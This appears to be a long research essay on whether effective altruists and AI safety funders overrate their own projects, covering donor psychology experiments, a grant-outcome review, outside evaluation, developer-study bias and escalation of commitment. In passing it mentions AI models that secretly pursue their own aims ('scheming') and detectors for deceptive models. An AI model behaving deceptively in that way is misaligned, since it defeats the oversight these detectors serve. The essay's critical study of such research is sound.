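Zhang's test requires an explicit estimate that others can recheck. By 2021 effective altruists had largely stopped publishing such estimates outside global health. Zhang was suspicious of this because verbal judgements are harder to criticise than numbers and just as easy to bias.

A commenter who knew the AI field thought there were good reasons for it. Nobody can run a randomised trial of an arms race between countries, and a useful model of one such question can take about a year to build. The commenter had recently chosen between jobs. The considerations included freedom to choose research topics, being able to speak publicly, and the risk that an employer might close. The commenter offered to bet at 100 to 1 that Zhang couldn't spend 1,000 hours and produce a model of that choice that covered most of what mattered and had well-founded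 inputs. Both may be right. A bad model can be worse than an informed judgement, but without any model an outsider can't tell whether the judgement leans toward what the person wanted.

Programmes that train AI safety researchers could provide better evidence, because they turn away many applicants. Suppose a programme finds that 80% of its graduates work in AI safety two years later. If it contacted the applicants it had narrowly rejected and found that 60% of them worked in AI safety too, it could claim credit for about 20 percentage points, a quarter of the original figure. The comparison would be better if the programme chose at random among applicants it found equally promising. The programme wouldn't need to ask graduates to imagine their lives without it, as 80,000 Hours and Cotra both had to. But it would still be measuring careers, not whether the graduates' research reduced any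 danger.

A survey in which AI safety researchers rated both their own line of research and everyone else's could reveal a bias more directly, but no such survey seems to exist. Even if most researchers rated their own work above average, the reason could be that people choose work they already rate highly. Researchers would learn more by asking newcomers to rate several projects, assigning each person to one at random, and asking again a year later. If people's ratings of their own project rose more than other people's ratings of it, working on it had changed their opinion. Some of that change might come from knowing the project better, so researchers should also ask them to predict results that an outsider could verify.

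### What a fair sample would look like

Zhang suggested that someone should review all of the movement's impact assessments, or a representative sample, and record the biases in them. For AI safety, reviewers should choose at random from a list of organisations and grants, so that neither high estimates nor openness affects which ones get checked. Larger grants should be more likely to be chosen, which would answer the criticism that Zhang had missed the most important decisions. Many of those chosen would have no published estimate, so funders would have to share their private reasoning with the reviewers.

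The reviewers should work from the underlying data and make their own estimates before they see the organisation's. They should also examine projects that funders turned down. If the original estimates are noisy but honest, re-analysis should lower them for funded projects and raise them for rejected ones, so the errors roughly cancel out over the whole set. If people overrate everything their own side does, the average across all the projects should fall too.

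Even a small study of this kind would be informative. If reviewers checked 20 randomly chosen estimates, and each was as likely to be revised up as down, 15 or more would be revised down only about 2% of the time. The reviewers would have to publish the result whichever way it came out. They would also have to record the size of each error, because fifteen estimates that were 10% too high would matter much less than one that had the wrong sign.

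## Do donors misjudge what their gifts achieve?

Donors who rely on an organisation's own figures take on any bias in them, and can add their own. A researcher sees when their detection tool fails a test, but the donor who paid for it may hear about the test only in a report from someone who wants another grant. Shoppers usually find out whether a product works by using it, whereas donors pay for things that other people use. In AI safety, even those people can't report whether the gift worked, because nobody can tell whether it prevented a catastrophe.

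Donors get the satisfaction of having helped, and perhaps some standing in the community. That satisfaction depends on what they believe the gift did, so they can be just as satisfied when the belief is false.

### Donors who never learn the result

The economist Paul Niehaus (2020), in *A theory of good intentions*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. He gives the example of someone who sponsors a child in a poor country and enjoys thinking that the child is eating well and attending school, even if the child has gone hungry or flunked out. The model has five steps:

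1. Chance settles a fact, *θ*, that the donor cares about but may never observe, such as whether a research group is any good.
2. The donor sees whatever evidence is available before giving.
3. The donor chooses a gift, *d*.
4. The donor sees whatever feedback arrives afterwards.
5. The donor settles on a belief about *θ* and gets the satisfaction that this belief allows.

The donor's payoff is

*u*(*d*) + E[*v*(*d*, *θ*)]

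Here *u*(*d*) is the donor's self-interest, which includes the money left after the gift, and *v*(*d*, *θ*) is the satisfaction the donor would get from knowing the real outcome. E is an average over the donor's final beliefs about *θ*, which may differ from the true odds. If donors always learned the truth, this would be the standard model of an altruist who cares about results.

Donors in the model believe the best they can. The only limit is that they can't believe something the evidence has ruled out.

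In an invented example, a donor can give a fixed sum to either a proven programme or a new research group. The programme would do 3 units of good. The research group has a 10% chance of doing 10 units and otherwise does nothing, so it does 1 unit on average. If the donor will never learn the result, they give to the research group and enjoy believing that it did 10 units of good. They would not want the group evaluated before they give, because nine times out of ten they would then choose the proven programme instead, and their average satisfaction would fall from 10 to 3.7.

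Now suppose the donor knows that somebody will publish the group's results after the gift. Backing the group without reading an evaluation would bring only 1 unit of satisfaction on average, and the proven programme would bring 3. Reading an accurate evaluation first would bring 3.7, so the donor now wants to see one. Niehaus proves more generally that donors never want feedback on a gift they have already made, and that beforehand they want only the evidence that helps them predict what they will have to learn later.

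The people a donor wants to help are worse off when the donor doesn't know what the gift achieves. The donor who expects no feedback does 1 unit of good on average, while the donor who reads the evaluation does 3.7. Niehaus doesn't discuss AI safety, but donors to AI safety usually can't expect feedback.

People are probably less free to believe what they like than the model assumes. Its donors would be just as happy with a one-in-a-million chance of success as with a 10% chance, as long as nobody had ruled it out. Real donors presumably find it harder to believe in such remote chances. Funding a long shot also doesn't prove that a donor is deluded. If the research group had a 10% chance of achieving 100 units, it would be the better choice for someone who cared only about results.

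Niehaus also works out what a charity should tell donors to raise as much money as possible. Donors who give out of guilt would like to believe that the need is small and that nothing helps, so the charity should show them evidence of both need and effectiveness. Donors who want to make a difference would like to believe that the need is great and the charity effective, so the charity should tell them as little as possible. In the model, these donors care about their counterfactual impact. If effective altruists do too, as they say, the charities they support have the least to gain from informing them.

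Honesty can also hurt the people a charity serves. Better information directs money to better projects, but it disappoints donors, who may then give less. Niehaus thinks this is why some people who know their project doesn't work hesitate to say so. They may be right that the news would reduce support for their whole field. An AI safety researcher who has given up on a popular method could stay quiet for the same reason.

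### Do donors look for evidence?

Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity, but in a 2012 survey cited by Niehaus, only 3% of donors even claimed to have compared the effectiveness of different options. The Hewlett Foundation ended a $12 million programme to promote evidence-based giving because most donors weren't looking for evidence. For someone giving $50, though, a few hours of research can take more time than it is worth, regardless of what the donor wants to believe. That explanation is less convincing for people who give away millions.

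Niehaus cites laboratory studies in which people avoided learning how their actions had affected others. He also cites an experiment by Jhunjhunwala (2017) as support, but writes that expecting feedback reduced people's efforts to learn beforehand, which is the opposite of what his model predicts. This may be a slip, since he then treats the result as evidence that a lack of feedback keeps donors naive.

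The evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse is stronger. In a 2007 experiment by Dana and colleagues, people acted more selfishly when they could avoid finding out what their choice would do to someone else. The original analysis had only 35 participants, but Ahumada, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 213 Pittsburgh undergraduates and found an effect of similar size (*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, 2022).

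People can also use uncertainty about whether a gift will help as an excuse not to give. For *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) recruited 100 Stanford undergraduates and first found out how large a donation to the American Red Cross each student considered as good as receiving $10. The students then chose between sure payments and lotteries, each of which benefited either the student or the Red Cross.

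When students chose between a risky donation and a certain one, a 5% chance that the Red Cross would get nothing lowered the value they put on the risky donation by 8%. When the alternative was money for themselves, the same 5% risk lowered that value by 32%. They hadn't misunderstood the odds, since the same risk mattered less to them when they had nothing to gain by objecting to it.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Exley's main analysis included only 57 of the students. Ahumada and colleagues repeated a shorter version, with a local children's hospital as the charity, and analysed 56 participants. Putting the students' own money at stake lowered the value they placed on a risky donation by an average of 4.7 percentage points across all levels of risk, compared with 9.8 in the original. Exley had also found that people who used one kind of excuse were more likely to use another, but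 Ahumada and colleagues did not replicate this result.

Exley's results also partly test Niehaus's theory, as she recognised. If people get a warm glow from imagining that their gift worked, they might care less about risk to a charity than about risk to themselves. When the students didn't have to choose between themselves and the Red Cross, they treated the two risks almost identically. But Exley told them the exact odds, which leaves less room for wishful thinking than a grant application does.

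People can also use charity ratings as an excuse not to give. In a later paper, *Using Charity Performance Metrics as an Excuse Not to Give*, Exley had online workers make choices about donations to Make-A-Wish Foundation chapters with different ratings. In one experiment with about 200 workers, they valued a lower-rated chapter about 14 percentage points less when the alternative was money for themselves than when it was money for the top-rated chapter. Exley let some of them redirect their donations to the top-rated chapter if they correctly counted the zeros in a list of 400 numbers. This group used low ratings as an excuse about as much as the other workers did. Only 8% of the group counted correctly, and 61% didn't submit an answer. The task was tedious and each choice involved $2 or less, so many may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

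Exley showed people the ratings, so her experiments don't test whether they would have looked for ratings themselves. In a column for VoxEU, she left open whether some people deliberately seek or avoid information about charities to find excuses.

People who already give can also pass up a chance to do more good. In *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, Null asked more than 200 donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, although these had similar missions, even when some would have received more matching money per dollar. They therefore gave up matching funds that a more concentrated gift would have attracted. They may have enjoyed supporting several charities or been unsure which was best.

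The two biases can affect the same donor at different times. While people are deciding whether to give, excuses for keeping the money lower their estimate of what a gift would do. After they give, the wish to have helped can raise that estimate. A survey of past donors would therefore show more optimism than a survey of people a charity has just asked for money.

None of these experiments recruited effective altruists, who may well behave differently. Effective altruists say they care about effectiveness, and many let a specialist evaluator choose for them. Those who have pledged a tenth of their income also have less need of an excuse to keep it, because they have already decided to give it away. But when they choose where to give it, they can still favour the cause they would most like to believe in.

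### A recommendation people wanted

Giving Green recommends ways to donate to fight climate change. Its early reception involved effective altruists, though not AI safety work. Soon after it launched, people in the movement shared its recommendations widely and some donated accordingly. High Impact Athletes, an organisation on the edge of the movement, repeated the recommendations, and the *Atlantic* and Vox published favourable coverage.

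One critic then examined several of the original recommendations and in each case found the analysis too worrying to agree with the conclusion. Linch Zhang included Giving Green among his examples of possible motivated reasoning. He thought effective altruists were enthusiastic early on because they wanted to support a climate charity that didn't sound "weird", and that this gave them less reason to check the work.

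Zhang hadn't checked Giving Green's sources and relied on one critic's judgment. Donors may also have assumed that somebody else had done the checking, a mistake people can make whether or not they welcome a recommendation. A better test would compare how long effective altruists take to challenge welcome and unwelcome recommendations of similar quality. Still, the case shows that people in a movement devoted to evidence can repeat a recommendation before anyone has examined it closely.

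### How one fund's bets turned out

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked what had become of the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 grants at least two years after it made them. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement lists 21 grantees and a total of $875,150, and gives the fund's reasoning. During that round, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two weeks.

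Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and graded the results against what the fund had hoped for. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a possible conflict of interest. The other 23 came out as follows:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
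| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, which is roughly what one would see if the grantmakers were unbiased. But Sempere could find very little about another six, which had received 36% of the money. If all six of those failed, twelve grants did worse than expected, twice as many as did better.

Sempere called the result a 30 to 40% success rate and found it "intuitively disappointing". By his own count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, met or exceeded expectations. He added that some failures are a sign of healthy risk-taking. A fund that makes risky grants can do well even if most of them fail, provided one is an enormous success.

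The grades measure success against expectations, so a grantmaker who expected little could score well, and they are weak evidence of impact. Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected because his average audience had grown from about 20,000 views to 107,000. It was still uncertain whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors, or changed society in some other way. A $50,000 grant to a rationalist community centre in Moscow counted as a success largely because its organiser said the money had kept it going until 2020.

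Sempere worked mostly alone and deliberately kept the project short. At first he took a lack of information about a grant as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find. He shared his full notes with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them, because a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the review was wrong. As a result, donors can't check most of the grades.

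His results may not apply to later grants either. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) announcement reports a new team, led by Asya Bergal, and 27 grants worth about $1.65 million since November 2020.

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done such a check. Niehaus's theory would explain this, since donors in his model don't want to know how a past gift turned out. But donors may instead have decided that even a limited check wasn't worth their time. Sempere avoided contacting most grantees because it would have made the project considerably more work.

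### When the donors work at AI companies

Much larger gifts may soon come from people who build AI. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* All seven co-founders had already pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company went public on 19 November. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund.

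Other staff have made smaller commitments. The Swedish article *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (Dagens PS), citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo reports that charities are already courting AI company employees, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. Only part of the money will reach AI safety, because global health and animal welfare charities are competing for it too.

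These donors' wealth depends on the company's value. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after four months, warning publicly that AI could end humanity. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit before any of his equity vested and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Colleagues who keep their shares do gain from a higher valuation, and a promise to give most of the shares away doesn't entirely remove that incentive, because a higher share price also makes the gift larger. Within a week of the listing, the shares had fallen below the offer price, which reduced the value of the founders' promised gifts.

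The founders can also point to a long interest in giving well. Jared Kaplan, one of them, recalled a car ride with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both were doctoral students and talked about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". This interest may make them more demanding donors than most, but the memory of one conversation is weak evidence of how they will judge their own gifts.

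Most of the money has been promised but not yet given. Dagens PS notes that the founders can withdraw their pledges, and KSL reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Fortune (2026) mentions critics who say that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires, haven't yet kept it.

When the shares become available, employees who haven't committed them will have to choose between keeping the money and giving it away, the kind of choice that produced excuses in Exley's experiments. AI safety projects are uncertain enough that these employees could find plenty of reasons to keep the money. Employees who irrevocably transferred their shares to a charitable fund before choosing recipients would be comparing charities with each other, so they would gain nothing by finding fault with all of them. They would still have reason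 to think well of the ones they had chosen.

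## Does review by outsiders produce better estimates?

Advice to "get an outside perspective" on a project can mean either of two checks. The outside view is an estimate that starts from how similar projects turned out, not from the details of one's own. Anyone can make this estimate, including the team doing the work. Outside review is an assessment by people who gain no money or standing from a favourable result.

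People can easily use a disinterested reviewer without looking up similar projects, or look them up without using a reviewer. A reviewer who doesn't look them up may simply believe a well-written grant application. A team that looks them up itself may count only the ones that make its own prospects seem good.

### Starting from the record

Planners of large construction projects call the outside view reference-class forecasting. Before they discuss how a new railway differs from earlier ones, they look up how far those ran over budget. If the earlier railways cost 40% more than planned on average, they forecast that a line budgeted at $1 billion will cost $1.4 billion. They can do this because the costs of finished railways are public.

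The team behind the deception detector could do something similar to estimate the probability that their research will produce a tool that at least one AI developer adopts. Suppose they list 40 comparable research agendas that began at least five years ago and find that 4 produced a tool that a developer adopted. They would then start from 10%.

The team then takes into account that a company has already agreed to test its tool. Three of the 4 successful agendas and 9 of the 36 failures had such a partner. That is 3 successes in 12, so the team raises its estimate to 25%. If it had considered only the merits of its idea, it might have said 60%. The 25% figure is based on only 12 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

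The choice of comparison class matters at least as much. If the team found its 40 agendas by searching published papers, it missed those that people abandoned before writing anything up. Adding 60 of these would lower the success rate to 4%. The team could also argue for counting only agendas from experienced researchers at well-funded organisations. If three of ten such agendas succeeded, the rate would be 30%. Each choice is defensible, but the project looks seven and a half times as valuable at 30% as it does at 4%.

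Education researchers usually put the typical effect of an educational programme at 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. But in 141 large trials commissioned by two national bodies in Britain and the United States, with more than 1.2 million students, the average effect was 0.06. One likely reason is that commissioned trials are published whatever they find. According to *A framework for learning from null results*, the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government archive of education studies, probably lacks many failures. Even there, around half of the randomised trials in mathematics and literacy found no effect.

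Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation* cites a related rule of thumb from the sociologist Peter Rossi that more rigorous evaluations are less likely to detect an effect. If this also holds in AI safety, a team should compare itself with rigorously evaluated projects rather than with those whose founders reported success.

Writing down the comparison class before counting the successes makes it harder to choose a flattering one, and so does reporting the results for two or three classes. But past cases can inform only some parts of an impact estimate. They may show how often research succeeds and how often companies use it, but they can't supply the probability of an AI catastrophe, because no past century had advanced AI.

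### When developers test their own programmes

American schools must choose programmes backed by evidence to get certain federal funds, so companies that sell reading and mathematics programmes often test their own products or pay someone else to. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared these tests with independent ones in the What Works Clearinghouse. For the same programme, the developers' studies reported effects 1.7 times as large on average.

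An earlier draft of the analysis covered 96 independent studies and 73 with ties to the developer, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds, so the comparison within programmes uses a fairly small sample. It is still the most useful comparison, because it rules out the explanation that developers who run studies just have better products.

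Rebecca Wolf, the lead author, suspects that companies call a failed trial a "pilot" and don't publish it. Other causes are visible in the details of a study. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled one that excluded struggling students who hadn't finished the programme but kept weak readers in the comparison group.

Developers also write their own tests. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) reports that when Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin analysed 645 studies, effects were roughly twice as large on measures the experimenters had made as on independent ones. Wolf et al. found a similar gap that differences in delivery or study quality didn't explain. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things. An AI safety team could innocently make the same mistake by building a deception detector and then testing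 it on deceptive models it had trained itself.

Criminologists have found the same pattern in 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from offending. Evaluators with a lot of influence over the treatment reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators did. Effects also grew with the evaluator's involvement in 11 of the 12 earlier meta-analyses that had tested for this.

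Evidence from school and family programmes mostly suggests that evaluators with a stake in a programme report larger effects. In *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, independent evaluators reported significantly smaller effects than researchers who had helped design or deliver the programme. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* cites an analysis of parenting and early family programmes in which studies with a likely conflict of interest also had larger effects, but the difference was not statistically significant.

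### Bias or better delivery?

The developers' results could also be larger because developers run their programmes better. They know which parts matter, train the staff and notice when something goes wrong. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* offers this as one explanation for the larger reductions in bullying when developers took part in the evaluation. Olds (2009) argued in *In Support of Disciplined Passion* that sceptics pay too little attention to how hard it is to reproduce a programme in a new place. Olds has developed and tested programmes himself, so he has both a stake in the argument and experience of the difficulty.

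Better delivery can't explain every case. Independent evaluators of Reconnecting Youth, a group programme for teenagers at risk of drug abuse, found that it increased harmful behaviour and did more harm where staff followed it more closely.

Independent evaluators also don't always report worse results. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, described 12 randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, where offenders typically meet their victims. They evaluated four of the trials themselves, in Canberra, while also helping the police deliver the programme. On average, those four showed no effect on reconvictions over two years. Independent evaluators analysed the other eight, in Britain and Indianapolis, and found a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations, which is small but clearly different from zero.

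The places and the offenders differed, and police leadership in Canberra kept changing, so this comparison can't show that the developers were biased against their own programme. They did look hard for harm. When they compared white and Aboriginal offenders, they found that arrests of Aboriginal offenders rose by more than 300% after the conferences, with no such rise among those who went to court. None of the independent evaluators reported checking for a difference by race.

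The British evaluation also shows that a programme's developers can influence an independent review. Before the report came out, Sherman, one of the developers, told the evaluator, Joanna Shapland, that counting how many people reoffended, instead of how often, would be unfair to the programme. He also suggested pooling the trials. She added the pooled analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across seven trials, none of which was conclusive alone. His advice may have been statistically sound, but it led to the report's most favourable finding.

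Sherman and Strang think some evaluators want to "get a scalp", because disproving a popular programme attracts attention, while others need repeat contracts from a funder who would like good news. Their example of a harmful negative result is an experiment on police patrols in Kansas City, which covered only 15 patrol areas. The differences in robbery were large but not statistically significant. The conclusion that patrols made no difference misled the field for almost two decades, until a trial with 110 locations found the opposite.

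Together, these studies give good reason to expect lower estimates from outsiders, and some reason to think the lower estimates are usually nearer the truth. They don't justify dividing an AI safety team's estimate by 1.7, a figure that comes from school test scores and reflects hidden failures, convenient tests and perhaps better delivery in unknown proportions.

In AI safety, a test could separate the effect of how well a detector is operated from the effect of who scores it. The team that built the detector would operate it, so nobody could blame a bad result on poor operation. Outsiders would choose the AI models and score the answers. If the detector did well when its builders scored the answers and badly when outsiders did, the builders' skill in operating it couldn't explain the difference.

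### What people have tried in AI safety

In 2021 Nuño Sempere published shallow evaluations of several organisations that work on the long-term future. He set out the questions that a numerical estimate of each organisation's impact would have to answer, but did not give figures that donors could use to rank the organisations. The evaluations gave donors an independent description of the work and a list of uncertainties. There is no public sign that a large donor moved money because of them.

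Checks by funders have had clearer results. After Cotra's interviews, 80,000 Hours changed how it measured career changes. Cotra worked for a major funder in the same movement, so she was not really an outsider, but she could get people to talk to her and 80,000 Hours had a strong reason to listen.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, regardless of their views on AI, and paid them to study the danger from AI and discuss it with people who were worried. Afterwards, the superforecasters gave a much lower probability of catastrophe than insiders in effective altruism did. Their record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI, and nobody can yet say which group was right. But a researcher who uses the insiders' figure can still recalculate with the superforecasters' figure and see how much of the estimated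 impact is left.

Contests for criticism, sometimes called red-teaming contests, invite anyone to attack the movement's ideas for a prize. They bring in people a funder would never have thought to hire. But most entrants are unpaid, and the organisers choose the judges. Nobody seems to have tracked whether winning entries changed any grants.

Many AI safety researchers avoid peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

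Researchers who avoid outside review may repeat earlier work. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods, and a reviewer from the older field could have pointed those methods out. This avoidance may be becoming rarer. One reader who replied to the critique in Transformer said that most researchers in the MATS programme do publish at a main conference, and another said that most of the critique felt a few years out of date.

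Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and new. A donor also needs to know whether it makes a catastrophe less likely, which even good peer review doesn't assess. Reviewers can also miss a consistent bias when each of a paper's choices is reasonable on its own, as the reviewers of the medical device paper did.

Review inside AI companies can make estimates worse. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that most of their comments were about appearances rather than rigour. Another former employee, a researcher, said claims about how good AI will be face a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. These reviewers are outside the research team but have a stake in what it publishes.

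### Who counts as an outsider?

A reviewer can work for a different organisation and still depend on the same funders. A small group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of the training and research in AI safety, so a reviewer who judges a grantee harshly may be criticising their own funder's judgment.

Outside reviewers can share assumptions with the people whose work they review, and this is harder to spot than shared funding. Some researchers recently compared the study of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They warned that a small, overlapping set of authors who worry about AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A reviewer with the same worry could check every calculation in a paper on scheming and still accept its interpretation.

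People who think the danger from AI is small are the obvious outside reviewers, but they have little reason to do the work. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has a duty to say so, a community that will help, and a chance of being paid, while someone who doesn't believe it usually moves on to something else. The few who do write criticism are often angry or do it for the fun of mocking people. One sceptic had earned nothing from numerous articles on the subject, and admitted to writing them for entertainment and out of irritation with certain prominent figures.

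Insiders who read only what reaches them will therefore find careful arguments on their own side and sneering on the other, whether or not they are right. The absence of a good rebuttal is weak evidence for their view when nobody has been paid to write one. The sceptics may still be wrong. People who worried about the ozone layer also cared more about the issue than those who didn't, and their worries were correct.

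Insiders may also ignore careful critics. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote a peer-reviewed paper against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself to superhuman levels, and it got modest attention on the EA Forum. A hostile magazine article about effective altruism drew many replies at around the same time. This is one reader's impression of two cases, but it suggests that hostile critics get more response than careful ones.

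One objection is that paying hostile critics doesn't make them careful. Much of the early writing on AI risk came from people who gained neither money nor friends from it, which suggests that good work depends on character. This objection seems partly right. Payment is more likely to produce good reviews from careful people who are indifferent to the subject than from people who already hate it.

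Outsiders may also not know enough. A machine-learning professor could judge whether a detector works but not know which companies' safety teams would use it. A professional forecaster could predict who would use it but be unable to judge whether it works. Some of Transformer's readers doubted that universities had much to teach, and one called academia "entirely captured" because grant committees reward small, predictable steps.

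But different reviewers can judge different parts of the estimate. The professor can assess the chance of technical success, former staff of AI companies can assess the chance of adoption, and forecasters can estimate the probability of catastrophe. None of them needs to be an expert on AI safety as a whole, and a team that wanted to inflate its estimate would have to persuade each of them separately.

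Sometimes there are too few outsiders to compare with insiders. A review of Triple P, a widely used parenting programme, found 33 eligible studies, but people affiliated with the programme had written 32 of them, so the reviewers couldn't work out what difference affiliation made. Many lines of AI safety research are probably in the same position, since only people who believe in them have tried them.

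### A workable design

Neither the team nor the grantmaker who chose it should pick the reviewers, because both look better if the project succeeds. Several funders could pay into a common pool, and someone independent of them could draw names from a list of qualified people. The team could object to a name, and the final report would include its reasons. Reviewers should get a fixed fee in advance and be barred from applying to the same funders for a year or two, so that they have no next contract to protect.

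At least one reviewer should think AI safety work is less valuable than its funders do, and another should know the technical field well. They should write their estimates separately before they talk, because otherwise a confident specialist could determine the group's estimate in the first meeting. They should also look for errors in both directions. A reviewer who looks only for exaggeration will find some in almost any project and will miss the factors the team underestimated.

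Before the reviewers see any results, they and the team should write down:

- the comparison class, including abandoned projects
- the outcome that counts as success, and who will measure it
- which trials and cases they will include, and what would justify leaving one out

Wolf and her colleagues recommend a similar commitment for education studies, and a society of education researchers opened a registry for such studies in 2018. Schools often need changes partway through a trial, and AI research changes faster. The team should be free to change its methods as long as it records the date of each change and the reason for it.

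The reviewers should publish their estimates and the team's reply, even if people dislike the estimates. They should also publish their own ties to the people they reviewed, because trusting people to disclose such ties works badly. In *Disclosure of Financial Conflicts of Interests*, Eisner, Humphreys and colleagues (2015) examined articles that the developers of four psychosocial treatments had co-written about their own treatments. Disclosures were missing, incomplete or partly misleading in 71% of the articles, according to PsyPost's *Two-thirds of studies on psychosocial treatments fail to declare conflicts of interest*. Journals corrected 65 of the articles after the researchers complained.

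Publishing everything could be cruel to an individual researcher who took a reasonable risk, which is why Sempere kept his notes on individual grants private. For small grants to individuals, reviewers could publish only the totals. A year later, the funder should add a line on what it changed because of the review, so people can judge the reviews as well as the projects.

Outside review costs money, so it makes sense mainly for large grants. Suppose a review costs $30,000, and one in ten leads a funder to move $1 million from a project that does nothing to one that does as much good as a typical grant. Ten reviews would then cost $300,000 and redirect $1 million to useful work. If the grants were only $50,000 each, ten reviews would cost six times the amount they redirected, and the funder would do better to review a small random sample.

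## Do quitting criteria set in advance help people stop?

A critical review helps only if someone acts on it, and that decision often falls to the people who started the project. Quitting criteria are observable conditions, written down in advance, under which a person or team will stop a line of work. The team building the deception detector might agree at the start to stop if the tool hasn't beaten a simpler method by next summer. By then they will have published papers about the tool, hired staff and told funders that it is promising, so they will find it much harder to set a fair standard.

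### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to invest more in a failing course of action, particularly one they chose themselves. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students made investment decisions for an imaginary company. They committed the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

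Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 online workers. Some participants chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them saw five years of results and then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. The division that had received the first investment got these average amounts:

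| | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| It did well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| It did badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

As in Staw's experiment, people gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves. But they gave less after bad results, whereas Staw's students had given more, and there was no clear sign that having made the choice mattered more when results were bad. Those who had made the first choice still gave the failing division $1.4 million more than the others did, but they weren't necessarily trying to justify themselves. They had presumably picked the division they thought was better, while the others may have disagreed with the choice they were given.

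The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page in FORRT's online record of replications lists two more attempts to repeat Staw's work. One failed and the other had mixed results.

The wider literature gives more support to the general idea. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of what makes people escalate. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* reports that it covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more time or money. But most experiments in this field use hypothetical scenarios, and almost none has tested the effect of personal responsibility when the consequences were real. The literature makes escalation a reasonable worry in AI safety, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

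Persistence can also improve a person's standing. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, observers rated decision makers who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy than those who backed out, and entrusted them with 29% more money. That trust had some basis, because the people who escalated returned 15% more money. A research director who ends a programme may therefore lose some trust even if ending it is right. They may also lose friends and a sense of purpose, as people who left the movement have described.

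### Do people quit too late?

Stopping too early is also a mistake. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* pairs abandoning a successful course too soon with persisting too long in a futile one. The money and years already spent can't show which error a team is about to make, because they can't be recovered either way. It makes sense to continue if the remaining work will probably do more good than the best other use of the same people's time. That test could justify continuing a theoretical project with nothing to show after three years, or stopping one that has produced a dozen published papers.

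The economist Steven Levitt tested which error is more common in personal decisions by inviting people who couldn't make up their minds to flip a virtual coin on his website, where heads meant they should make a change. NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* reports more than 20,000 flips in a year, on questions from divorce to hair colour. Levitt (2021) found in *Heads or Tails* that on important decisions, such as quitting a job, people who got heads were more likely to make the change and were happier six months later than those who got tails. If undecided people judged their options well, the two groups should have been about equally happy.

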